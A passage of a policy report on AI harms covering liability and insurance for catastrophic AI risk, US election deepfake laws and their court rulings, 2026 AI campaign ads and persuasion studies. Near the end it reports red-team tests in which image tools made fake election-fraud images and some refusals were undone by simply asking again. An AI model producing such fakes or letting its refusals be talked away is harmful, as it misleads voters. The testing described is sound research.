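All three remedies assume that the harm is a sum of losses to individuals. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argues that some harm is not. She uses the example of a biased facial recognition system to distinguish individual, collective and societal harm. Someone the system misidentifies because of their skin colour suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the total harm to everyone it misidentifies this way. But people the system never scans also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is *societal harm*. The same is true of elections and the rule of law, since someone who has never been to court still loses something when courts become unreliable.

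Smuha gives three reasons why individual lawsuits protect such interests poorly. People often don't know an AI system has affected them, or can't prove it (the "knowledge gap problem"). Even if they know, their loss may be too small to justify the cost of suing (the "threshold problem"). And they may have agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted, although it also affects others (the "egocentrism problem"). For example, a user who trades personal data for a free app may help a campaign target a neighbour who never agreed to this. A class action addresses the threshold problem but does much less about the other two.

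Environmental law has dealt with similar difficulties for decades. One car's exhaust harms nobody noticeably, the damage appears years later, and it reaches people in other countries. Smuha proposes borrowing three mechanisms that the EU uses against pollution:

- Public oversight, including an assessment of a project's likely effects before it begins, with a chance for the public to comment.
- Public monitoring by a body like the European Environment Agency, which publishes independent data on the state of the environment.
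- Procedural rights for everyone, with no need to show personal harm. Under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, members of the public can obtain information, take part in decisions and challenge unlawful ones in court.

A benefits office wanting to use AI to detect fraud would have to publish an assessment of the system's effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law, answer comments, and open the system to independent audits. If the office skipped these steps, any member of the public could go to court. In the Dutch childcare-benefit case, these steps might have exposed the model's use of nationality before thousands of families were in debt.

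The model fits political fakes less well. It works best when a public authority makes a decision that citizens can inspect and challenge, and a campaign that posts a deepfake makes no such decision. Trust is also harder to measure than air pollution. Smuha concedes this and suggests breaking abstract interests into parts that researchers can track, as existing indices of the rule of law do. A right for anyone to sue would be particularly hard to establish in the United States. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that using one part of an ecosystem does not by itself entitle people to sue over damage to another part.

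### Making developers pay for catastrophes

The usual answer to defendants who can't pay is *compulsory insurance*, as many countries have for drivers. An insurer that can observe how careful each company is will charge careless companies more, so companies pay for risk every year rather than after a disaster. Shavell shows that a company insured this way takes the right amount of care. If the insurer can't observe care, a fully insured company has little reason to take any.

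Insurance would do most to discipline small AI developers, whose assets might not cover even a moderate accident. It would be less useful against a $1 trillion attack, because no insurer could pay for one and insurers have little data to price the risk with. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with the same problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and capping their total liability. Losses beyond the cap fall on the victims unless Congress pays.

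Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to insure or compensate. He therefore proposes that courts charge developers for those disasters in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay *punitive damages* (damages beyond the victim's loss) in proportion to the catastrophe it risked.

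The earlier example shows how the deterrence works. The developer runs a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and could pay only $100 billion, so it ignores an expected loss of $900 million a year. Suppose that the same carelessness also creates a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a near miss that does $10 million of harm. If *c* is the chance of the catastrophe, *H* its cost, *y* the developer's assets and *n* the chance of a near miss, the punitive damages for each near miss should be

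*c*(*H* − *y*)/*n*

which here is $900 million divided by 0.1, or $9 billion. The developer can pay that. The $200 million security programme, if it halves both chances, now saves the developer about $500 million a year, the same as it saves society, and the developer buys it. The logic is that of Shavell's *h*/*q*, in which the cases that reach court pay for the ones that don't.

A developer could save even more by preventing only the near misses. Suppose a $100 million filter cut the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% but left the chance of catastrophe unchanged. It would save the developer about $811 million a year in damages and society less than $1 million, and it would remove nearly all the warnings. In a discussion of this problem among readers of Weil's online summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, one reply proposes that the formula give heavy weight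 to elasticity, or how far precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. The filter's elasticity is zero, so the developer would owe no punitive damages for near misses of that kind and would gain nothing by hiding them.

A court would then have to estimate that elasticity as well as the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In the example, damages would be $90 billion if the court put the yearly chance at 1 in 100, but $12 billion if it chose 1 in 750. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation, and $9 billion in punitive damages would be 900 times the $10 million in compensation. If a catastrophe came without any near miss, the developer would pay no damages beforehand.

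Weil also wants *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which American courts already apply this rule. Under the more common negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing, and a court has to decide what careful means. Shavell's reason for strict liability is that courts judging negligence examine how carefully people do something but rarely ask whether they should do so much of it. Research and development is one of his examples. A developer that met the accepted standard of care could train and release ever more dangerous models without paying for the extra risk.

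Scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a useful way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. In Shavell's terms, Weil's approach depends on courts pricing near misses well enough to make up for a *y* that is far too low. If courts can't do this, policymakers will have to rely mainly on regulation. Weil's plan also includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, as Harvard College (2026) noted when announcing a talk by Weil.

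### The biases of risk regulation

Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, accepts much of the case for regulating AI before harm occurs, because AI systems are opaque, causes are hard to trace, and expert witnesses are expensive. But she warns that lawmakers who treat harms as risks also adopt the habits of *risk regulation*, the body of rules developed for chemicals, drugs and reactors.

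Officials tend to favour rules about harms they can measure. It is easier to set a safe level for a toxin than to say when a hiring system is fair, so harms to dignity or privacy are often left out. Rare attacks are also hard to measure. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk. Rules that depend on measurement best suit frequent, countable accidents, and may not cover lost trust or mass poisoning.

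Measurement can also hide political choices. To decide how much of a chemical people could safely eat, American regulators took results from animals and applied a safety factor of 100. That number was largely a judgment about how much caution the public deserved, although it looked scientific. Requiring a model to pass a certain test before release involves the same sort of judgment.

Risk regulation also addresses harm across populations, and it often gives an injured person no remedy. The draft EU AI Act that Kaminski examined contained no individual rights for people affected by AI systems. The final Act of 2024 lets people complain to a regulator and demand explanations of some decisions, but it provides no compensation. Regulation can also remove an existing remedy. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred an injured patient's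 claims under state law. Without lawsuits, regulators also lose a source of information about harms, and if they rely on the industry instead, they risk serving its interests.

The missing remedy matters a great deal to a family that a faulty model has accused of fraud, but less after a $1 trillion attack, because nobody could compensate the victims anyway. Kaminski's other complaint, that such rules focus on repairing a technology rather than on whether anyone should use it, applies to both kinds of harm.

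### Adapting to misuse

Liability and regulation try to change what companies and users do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urges governments to help the rest of society adapt too. It defines adaptation as reducing the damage from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. The main reason it gives is that controls on developers weaken as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

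Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain from a harmful use of AI to an initial harm and then to its wider impact, and society can intervene before each stage. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, *defence* stops the use from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the consequences if it succeeds. Against election manipulation, a government could criminalise interference, help voters check where a video came from and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons. Against a cyberattack on a power grid, it could get better at detecting intruders, use AI to find and patch weaknesses, and give hospitals backup power.

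A hospital generator works whether the blackout came from a terrorist, a faulty AI system or a storm, so nobody has to prove who caused it or agree on how likely it was. Adaptation can also make liability workable again, because it lowers *h*. If better emergency medicine cut the deaths in the attack from 100,000 to 10,000, the loss would fall to $100 billion, and the developer could pay all of it.

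One drawback is delay. Britain took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after scientists understood them, and AI changes much faster. Another is cost, since the public usually pays for generators and awareness campaigns, and developers don't contribute unless a tax or liability rule makes them. Some defences could also backfire, because voters who learn to look for fakes may start to doubt real recordings. Bernardi and colleagues offer their list as an aid to thinking and do not claim that any particular measure works.

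### The tools compared

| Tool | Harm it fits | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Individual lawsuit | Serious harm to one person by a known, solvent defendant | Small losses go unclaimed and huge ones unpaid |
| Class action | Many similar small losses | Courts reject members without a concrete injury |
| Statutory damages | Real losses that are hard to price | Total can far exceed the harm |
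| Public enforcement | Widespread harm that victims miss or ignore | Too few staff to detect most violations |
| Environmental-style rights | Damage to shared institutions | Little grip on private actors; hard to measure |
| Compulsory insurance | Large losses that insurers can price | No cover for the very largest |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Catastrophes that give warning | Developers may suppress the warnings alone |
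| Safety regulation | Grave or irreversible harm with measurable signs | Neglects the unmeasurable; often no redress |
| Societal adaptation | Both diffuse harms and attacks | Slow, and the public usually pays |

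## Election deepfake laws and why courts have blocked them

Most American states now have a law on election deepfakes. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) count 31 in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*. There are no federal rules on AI in elections, and Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, sees no consensus emerging among the states. California has two of the best-known laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 17, 2024. AB 2839 applies to people who spread deceptive election media, and AB 2655 to the large platforms that carry it.

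The litigation over both involves the same video, a mock campaign advertisement that Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire under the name Mr Reagan, released in July 2024. In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice describes Harris as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody. Elon Musk reposted it, and Newsom declared that it should be illegal. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says on its case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), that its lawyers sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills.

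### What AB 2839 prohibited

The law applies to "materially deceptive" content, which it defines as audio or visual media that someone intentionally created or altered digitally in a way that would lead a reasonable person to mistake it for an authentic record of what it shows. The definition does not depend on AI, and content made with ordinary editing software can meet it.

The law also covers only fakes with certain subjects and likely effects. One part covers fakes that show a candidate doing or saying something the candidate never did or said, if they are reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects". Other parts cover fakes of election officials, voting machines, ballots and polling places that are reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in the result. In each case, the law applies only if the person spreading the fake knows it is false or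 is reckless about whether it is.

The ban begins 120 days before an election and, for some content, continues until 60 days after it. For the November 3, 2026, election, it would have run from July 6 to as late as January 2, 2027. California's June primary has its own window, so the law would have applied for most of the year.

The government could sue, and so could any recipient of the content. A recipient could seek a court order, damages and legal fees, even from someone who had only reposted the fake. Broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages. Satire was legal only if the creator labeled it as manipulated for satire or parody, in text so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that legislators replaced an earlier draft's outright exemption for satire with this label requirement.

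### What AB 2655 required of platforms

AB 2655 uses nearly the same definition of deceptive content but places the duties on websites, search engines, advertising networks and social media platforms with at least a million Californian users. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, challenged the law, and its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes how the law would have worked. A platform must give Californians an easy way to report a fake and answer each report within 36 hours. If the fake meets the definition and the platform knows this or is reckless about it, the platform must remove it within 72 hours of the report, and must also find and remove copies. Outside the 120-day window, and for some advertisements within it, the platform must add a label instead.

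Under AB 2655, candidates, elected officials, election officials and government lawyers could sue to force a removal or a label. Nobody could sue over a wrongful removal, so a cautious platform would have had good reason to take down anything doubtful. The law exempted satire and parody, even without a label, but did not define them.

X Corp. has an interest in making these duties look unmanageable, but some of its examples are hard to dismiss. In August 2024 an account called Kamala HQ posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that when Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union, "sometimes the shoe fits". The words were real, but the clip changed their meaning by ending just before Vance added "but not me and not Donald Trump". A moderator would have had three days to decide whether the clip was an authentic record. X carries about 170 billion posts a year, and at least 866 people counted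 as candidates in that election cycle.

### The First Amendment ruling

Federal trial judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against it for good on August 29, 2025. His opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rests on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

Mendez first found three reasons to apply strict scrutiny, any of which is enough on its own. The law restricts speech based on content because it applies only to speech about elections. It also discriminates by viewpoint, since it punishes fakes that hurt a candidate or lower confidence in a result, but not fakes that flatter a candidate or raise confidence. And it treats speakers differently, because candidates may post labelled fakes of themselves while other people may not.

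California tried to avoid that test by comparing the law to bans on defamation and fraud, which courts have long allowed. Mendez found that the law went much further than those bans. A fraud claim requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. The law's focus on deliberate falsehood did not help either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which involved a man who lied about winning the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally protects even a knowing lie.

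Strict scrutiny required California to show that its law served a compelling interest and used the least restrictive means available. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them, but he listed several less restrictive options. The state could have relied on existing laws against defamation and invasion of privacy, let only injured candidates sue, or paid for public education about AI fakes.

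California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to answer. The challengers' expert replied that people were already checking claims on a large scale through crowd-sourced systems such as X's Community Notes and through X's chatbot, Grok. That evidence is fairly thin, because a widely used correction system can still reach most viewers too late. But the state bore the burden of proof, and Mendez concluded that California had not seriously explored the alternatives.

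The state argued that the law did not apply to Kohls's parodies, since obvious satire isn't an "authentic record". Mendez noted that some viewers had taken them for real, and that the law did not require anyone to be fooled. The option of adding a label did not save the law either, because forcing comedians to announce a joke "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the rule on text size, but Mendez answered that requiring labels only for satire would single out humour and leave more harmful, serious fakes unlabelled.

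Mendez also found the law too vague for people to know what it banned. The order protects only the named plaintiffs, who are Kohls, the satire site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who posts political humour. But the reasoning applies to the whole statute, and anyone else California tried to punish under it would cite the opinion.

### The argument for AB 2839

California's legislature passed AB 2839 by 32 votes to 6 in the Senate and 63 to 8 in the Assembly, and nobody had enforced it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that is usually wary of limits on online speech, considered these good reasons for judicial restraint. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, an outside submission supporting the state, argues that a judge should consider everything the law might apply to and strike down the whole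 law only if its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the legitimate ones.

EPIC thought the law had many legitimate uses. A fake video of an election official resembles the impersonation of a government officer, which is already a crime. A fake of a candidate resembles the unauthorised use of someone's name or likeness, for which people can already sue. EPIC wanted the court to strike any provisions that went too far and keep the rest, as the law itself provided.

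EPIC also doubted that counterspeech, the usual remedy for a political lie, works against deepfakes. Viewers cannot correct a fake they cannot recognise. False stories travel faster than corrections, and platforms that rank posts by engagement may never show the correction to the people who saw the fake. California made a similar argument in defending AB 2655, saying that the deepfakes in question are unprotected lies that cause "specific tangible harms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

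Mendez replied to EPIC that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so in every application, so it has no legitimate uses to weigh against the bad ones. This also makes it hard to save the law by striking some of its provisions. The provision on election officials is probably the most defensible, but it too covers only fakes that lower confidence in a result. A deepfake of an official falsely assuring voters that a flawed count was sound would not have violated it.

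### Harm without a boundary

Much of AB 2839's legal trouble arises because it was meant to prevent a diffuse harm. Comparing it with defamation law, which deals with a targeted harm, shows what the legislature had to change.

| | Defamation | AB 2839 | Mendez's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | To a person's reputation | Likely harm to reputation, electoral prospects or public confidence | Speculative, and depends on who is watching |
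| Who may sue | The person harmed | Any recipient, or the government | Invites malicious lawsuits that scare off lawful speech |
| Satire | Generally safe if no reasonable person would take it as fact | Legal only with a large label | The label drowns out the message |

Lost votes and lost trust are hard to prove, so the legislature required a prediction of harm instead of proof. But a fake can help and hurt a candidate at once. Mendez imagined an AI-made video in which a candidate calls for open borders and amnesty for undocumented immigrants. It might please the candidate's base and repel everyone else, so whether it harms the candidate's "electoral prospects" depends on who sees it. When Mendez asked whether the law covered the Harris parody, the state's lawyer would not take a position.

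The lack of a clear victim also explains why the law let any recipient sue, which resembles Smuha's remedy for harms to society. Mendez considered this the most significant way the law exceeded the traditional exceptions to free speech, because it let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar". Letting everyone challenge a government benefits algorithm does not raise this problem, because those suits would not target speech such as comedy.

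These laws catch satire for a related reason. A parody imitates a politician, often to make the politician look worse. If a law's only test is whether a fake is realistic and likely to cost votes, a good parody can meet it as easily as a fraud. A fraud differs from a parody in that its maker wants people to be deceived, but AB 2839 did not make that intent the test.

The legislature could have avoided some of the law's defects by requiring a smaller label and by treating flattering and damaging fakes alike. But covering flattering fakes too would restrict even more political speech, which would make the least-restrictive-means test harder to pass.

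### The Section 230 ruling

AB 2655 failed for a different reason, which was that Section 230 preempts it. Mendez ruled this from the bench on August 5, 2025, and the written judgment followed on August 20. Under the precedents of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, Section 230 blocks a state-law claim against an online service if the claim treats the service as a publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided.

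Only the second condition was in dispute. Mendez reasoned that deciding whether to take down a post is what publishers do, so punishing a platform for leaving one up treats it as the publisher, and that adding a label is similar to editing. The reporting system existed to support the removals and labels, so it failed too. It also conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects services that give users tools for restricting objectionable material, because a platform could face a lawsuit if the state thought its tool inadequate. Courthouse News quoted Mendez's conclusion that "no parts of this statute are severable".

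California has appealed and makes three main arguments. First, it argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no choice about what to remove. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking that choice away, and that platforms would still have to judge whether each video met the definition. Second, California argues that the law does not make platforms monitor their users. X Corp. answers that they would have to search for copies of anything they had removed. Third, California argues that platforms would be liable merely for disobeying a statute. This argument is the weakest, since it would exempt every state statute from Section 230. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee had warned the legislature that a challenge under Section 230 was likely.

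The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X Corp. and the video site Rumble, and it leaves their First Amendment claims undecided. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 protects. The appeal, No. 25-6138, concerns only AB 2655. The parties filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December. If it rules for California, the First Amendment challenge to AB 2655 will remain undecided.

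FIRE and TechFreedom, two free-speech groups supporting X Corp., argue in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) that California has not shown that election deepfakes are an existing problem, and that the law would suppress even true speech. A deepfake can quote its subject accurately, and the groups cite a Republican attack advertisement from March 2026 that used Senate candidate James Talarico's own words.

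Section 230 defeated AB 2655 for reasons that had little to do with the law's diffuse aim. FIRE and TechFreedom point out that a federal court has held that Section 230 also bars a state from enforcing its criminal law on child sexual abuse material against websites for what their users post. That law addresses a harm with very clear victims, so a state that wants platforms to remove deepfakes faces the same obstacle whatever the deepfakes show. Congress wrote Section 230 and can impose removal duties itself, as it has for intimate images.

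### Hawaii, Montana, Minnesota and Texas

Hawaii's 2024 law had much the same target as AB 2839. It covered deceptive media that risked changing how people vote or harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It applied from February of an election year until the general election. The Babylon Bee challenged this law too, and a federal court struck it down in January 2026.

Montana's milder law lets a campaign use a deepfake if it discloses it. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred state officials from enforcing the law against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). They had planned AI-made advertisements for the general election and feared prosecution. Watters found the fear legitimate because the state's Commissioner of Political Practices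 had already acted on complaints during the primary. She raised First Amendment concerns, but her order covers only these plaintiffs, so other campaigns in Montana still had to comply.

The Montana case suggests that disclosure rules are not as safe an option as some legislators think. Courts have generally treated them more leniently than bans, as Powers Gardner and Cleland note. But Mendez held that a rule forcing people to add a statement to political speech also faces strict scrutiny, at least outside campaign finance.

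Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the period before an election with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and state legislator Mary Franson challenged the law in September 2024. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it during the case, partly because Kohls labels the videos as parody and so seemed unlikely to face prosecution, and partly because Franson had waited too long to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

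Texas has the oldest of these laws and one of the narrowest. Its 2019 ban covers only fabricated videos of a real person doing something that never happened. The maker must intend both to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result, and must distribute the video within 30 days of an election. The ban is still in force, although Powers Gardner and Cleland acknowledge that nobody has challenged it as thoroughly as Kohls challenged California's. A Texas appeals court struck down a broader provision in the same statute.

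Courts have ruled against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, at least as applied to the people who sued. Most of the other 28 states still have theirs, but that does not show a law is constitutional if no court has reviewed it. Most of the judgments so far come from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind judges elsewhere.

### Lies about voting and the New Hampshire robocall

Mendez suggested that a California law might survive if it banned false statements of fact about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. The opinion cites Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, who thinks a narrow ban on lies about election procedures may be acceptable but that lies about candidates and campaigns should be immune.

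Lies about voting procedure are much easier to define. Whether the polls close at 8 p.m. does not depend on the viewer's politics, and someone who arrives too late because of a false closing time has lost the chance to vote. That harm is the same whether the liar used a cloned voice, an actor or a printed leaflet.

The best-known American election deepfake was close to this kind of lie. A few days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay home and save their vote for November, though voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in the general election. California's legislature cited the calls when it passed AB 2839, and Mendez accepted them as evidence of a real danger.

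The authorities did not need a deepfake law to pursue Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, fined him $6 million under existing rules against faking a caller ID. New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate under laws that predate deepfakes.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of every state charge. The defence had argued that the laws did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure that this argument decided the case. But it shows a weakness of narrow laws, because a guilty defendant can dispute each extra element that protects lawful speech. New Hampshire could close this gap by protecting any vote that the state conducts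 and any real person whose voice a caller copies, but the next gap would be harder to foresee.

### Punishing deception narrowly

Powers Gardner and Cleland want legislators to build on old laws like these. They argue that using AI should not change whether conduct is legal. They would punish lies about when, where and how to vote, impersonation of candidates or election officials, invented endorsements, and hiding who paid for a message. Prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The rules would apply only shortly before an election, and mainly to candidates, campaigns, political committees and paid consultants. Parody, satire and news reporting would stay legal.

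The proposal answers most of Mendez's objections. It replaces "electoral prospects" with a definite list of wrongs, and its intent requirement separates the fraudster from the satirist. How narrow it is depends on what "impersonation" means. If it means posing as a candidate to give voters instructions, the law would not have covered the "Death to America" video of a Senate candidate. If it means any realistic fake of a candidate that its maker intends people to believe, the law would cover that video, but judges would again have to decide which attacks on a politician are too misleading to allow.

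A more serious objection is that the proposal would leave the ambient effect almost untouched. Powers Gardner and Cleland themselves describe a fake that seems to fall outside it. The registrar of Los Angeles County reported that during California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. They write that election officials now worry less about fake advertisements than about fake evidence like this on election night. Altered footage of a count does not tell anyone when to vote, impersonate a candidate or invent an endorsement. Ordinary users can spread it, and it does harm after the polls close, when the proposed rules would no longer apply. AB 2839 was written for this case, with provisions on ballots and voting machines and 60 extra days of coverage.

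Even so, AB 2839 probably would not have done much for public trust. Californian lawsuits usually could not have reached the anonymous or foreign accounts that post fakes. Lawful fakes, including labelled satire, would have kept circulating and reminding voters that any video might be false. That reminder is enough to sustain some of the liar's dividend, even with perfect enforcement. Choosing a narrow law over a broad one therefore gives up less protection against the diffuse loss of trust than it first appears to, though it does weaken protection against fake evidence about a vote count.

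A state could write a separate narrow rule for that case, covering fabricated records of the voting or counting process that someone knowingly passes off as genuine. Officials could check such records against the original footage. To be neutral, the rule would also have to cover fakes that make a count look better than it was. No court has tested such a rule. For other election deepfakes, the remaining options are measures that restrict nobody's speech, such as public education and quick publication of original recordings. FIRE and TechFreedom cite research in which "inoculation", or teaching people in advance how political deepfakes work, helped them spot such fakes. How much a state should spend on these measures depends on how much AI fakes have changed votes and trust.

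### The European Union and South Korea

Governments without a First Amendment have more freedom to regulate deepfakes. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, whether or not it concerns politics. Creators of obviously satirical or artistic works may disclose this in a way that does not spoil the work, so they can avoid a screen-filling label like California's. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to include the name of whoever paid for them.

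South Korea is much stricter. Since January 2024, its election law has banned realistic deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. Such deepfakes must be labeled if they are used earlier in the campaign.

Neither system requires proof that a fake was likely to hurt a candidate or lower confidence in an election result, so neither has the vagueness that Mendez found in AB 2839. The Korean ban avoids that vagueness by covering harmless fakes as well as harmful ones, and an American court applying strict scrutiny would count that breadth against it.

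## What AI has measurably done to votes and trust

Election deepfake laws are based on the assumption that AI fakes change how people vote or what they trust. A fake loses a candidate a vote only if a voter sees it, believes it or is at least moved by it, and then votes differently or stays at home. Fakes may also lower trust, even in someone who spots every one, by making them more suspicious of real recordings. Researchers have good data on how many AI-made advertisements campaigns bought and on how far AI can shift opinions in experiments, but very little on how AI affects votes.

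### The advertisements of 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI-made advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having its staff look for AI visuals. Its first count, in May 2026, found 33 advertisements and about $20 million in spending. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed 164 advertisements in early September. By mid-October the count was 220 advertisements and $137 million. After the vote, Deck (2026) reported a higher final figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and attributed 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups. Fear of a backlash was still holding campaigns back in November 2025, according to a study cited by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but that fear seems to be fading.

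In September, 69% of the advertisements the project had found carried no AI disclaimer. The project's totals may be too low, but they are small compared with the rest of campaign advertising. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, which would put the AI-made share below 2%.

The count includes anything that campaigns made or enhanced with AI, whether or not it could fool anyone. In an advertisement from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, the Democrat James Talarico appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis and then draws his own crowned face in crayon. The advertisement quotes remarks Talarico made, but the scene is absurd, and an AI notice appears after 20 seconds. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (Walker, 2026) describes a more deceptive one,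 in which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walks beside New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and reminds him not to say "affordable". Hochul never said this, and the advertisement has no disclaimer. Both advertisements count equally, so the count doesn't measure deception.

Spending is an imperfect guide to exposure too, because it doesn't show how many people watched and leaves out what ordinary users and foreign governments post for free. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fake news stories for small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them.

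### What chatbots will make and recognise

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested AI tools between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud to six chatbots. All six rejected every claim, even when pressed. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected the chatbots to flatter users by agreeing with them, according to his interview in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). But half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example in which Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker would not rig an election, then wrongly added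 that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

The safeguards on images were much weaker. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to undo. When asked for a scene of ballot tampering, the image tool Runway showed ordinary mail instead of ballots, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked. The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots, most of which mistook them for real images, including ones they had generated themselves.

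California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't look for these labels. One company's tool may also be unable to read another's label.

In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the image tests on six generators and saw real improvement only from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. OpenAI's improvement may not extend far beyond those prompts. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports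 that the company's new image generator made false images about midterm candidates in 80% of tests.

These tests show what the tools will produce on request, but they don't measure how many people made such requests or how many voters saw the results. The text results suggest a benefit, because a chatbot that rejects conspiracy theories may talk some of its users out of them, and Norden estimates that about half of Americans now use chatbots. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking with a chatbot reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. AI could therefore be making political beliefs more accurate overall, even if its image tools make some of them less accurate.

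### How far a chatbot can shift opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The study covered 707 political issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

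The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's views by almost 12 points, compared with 8.6 for an earlier version. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the first experiment remained. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the models persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
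| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain request to persuade | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
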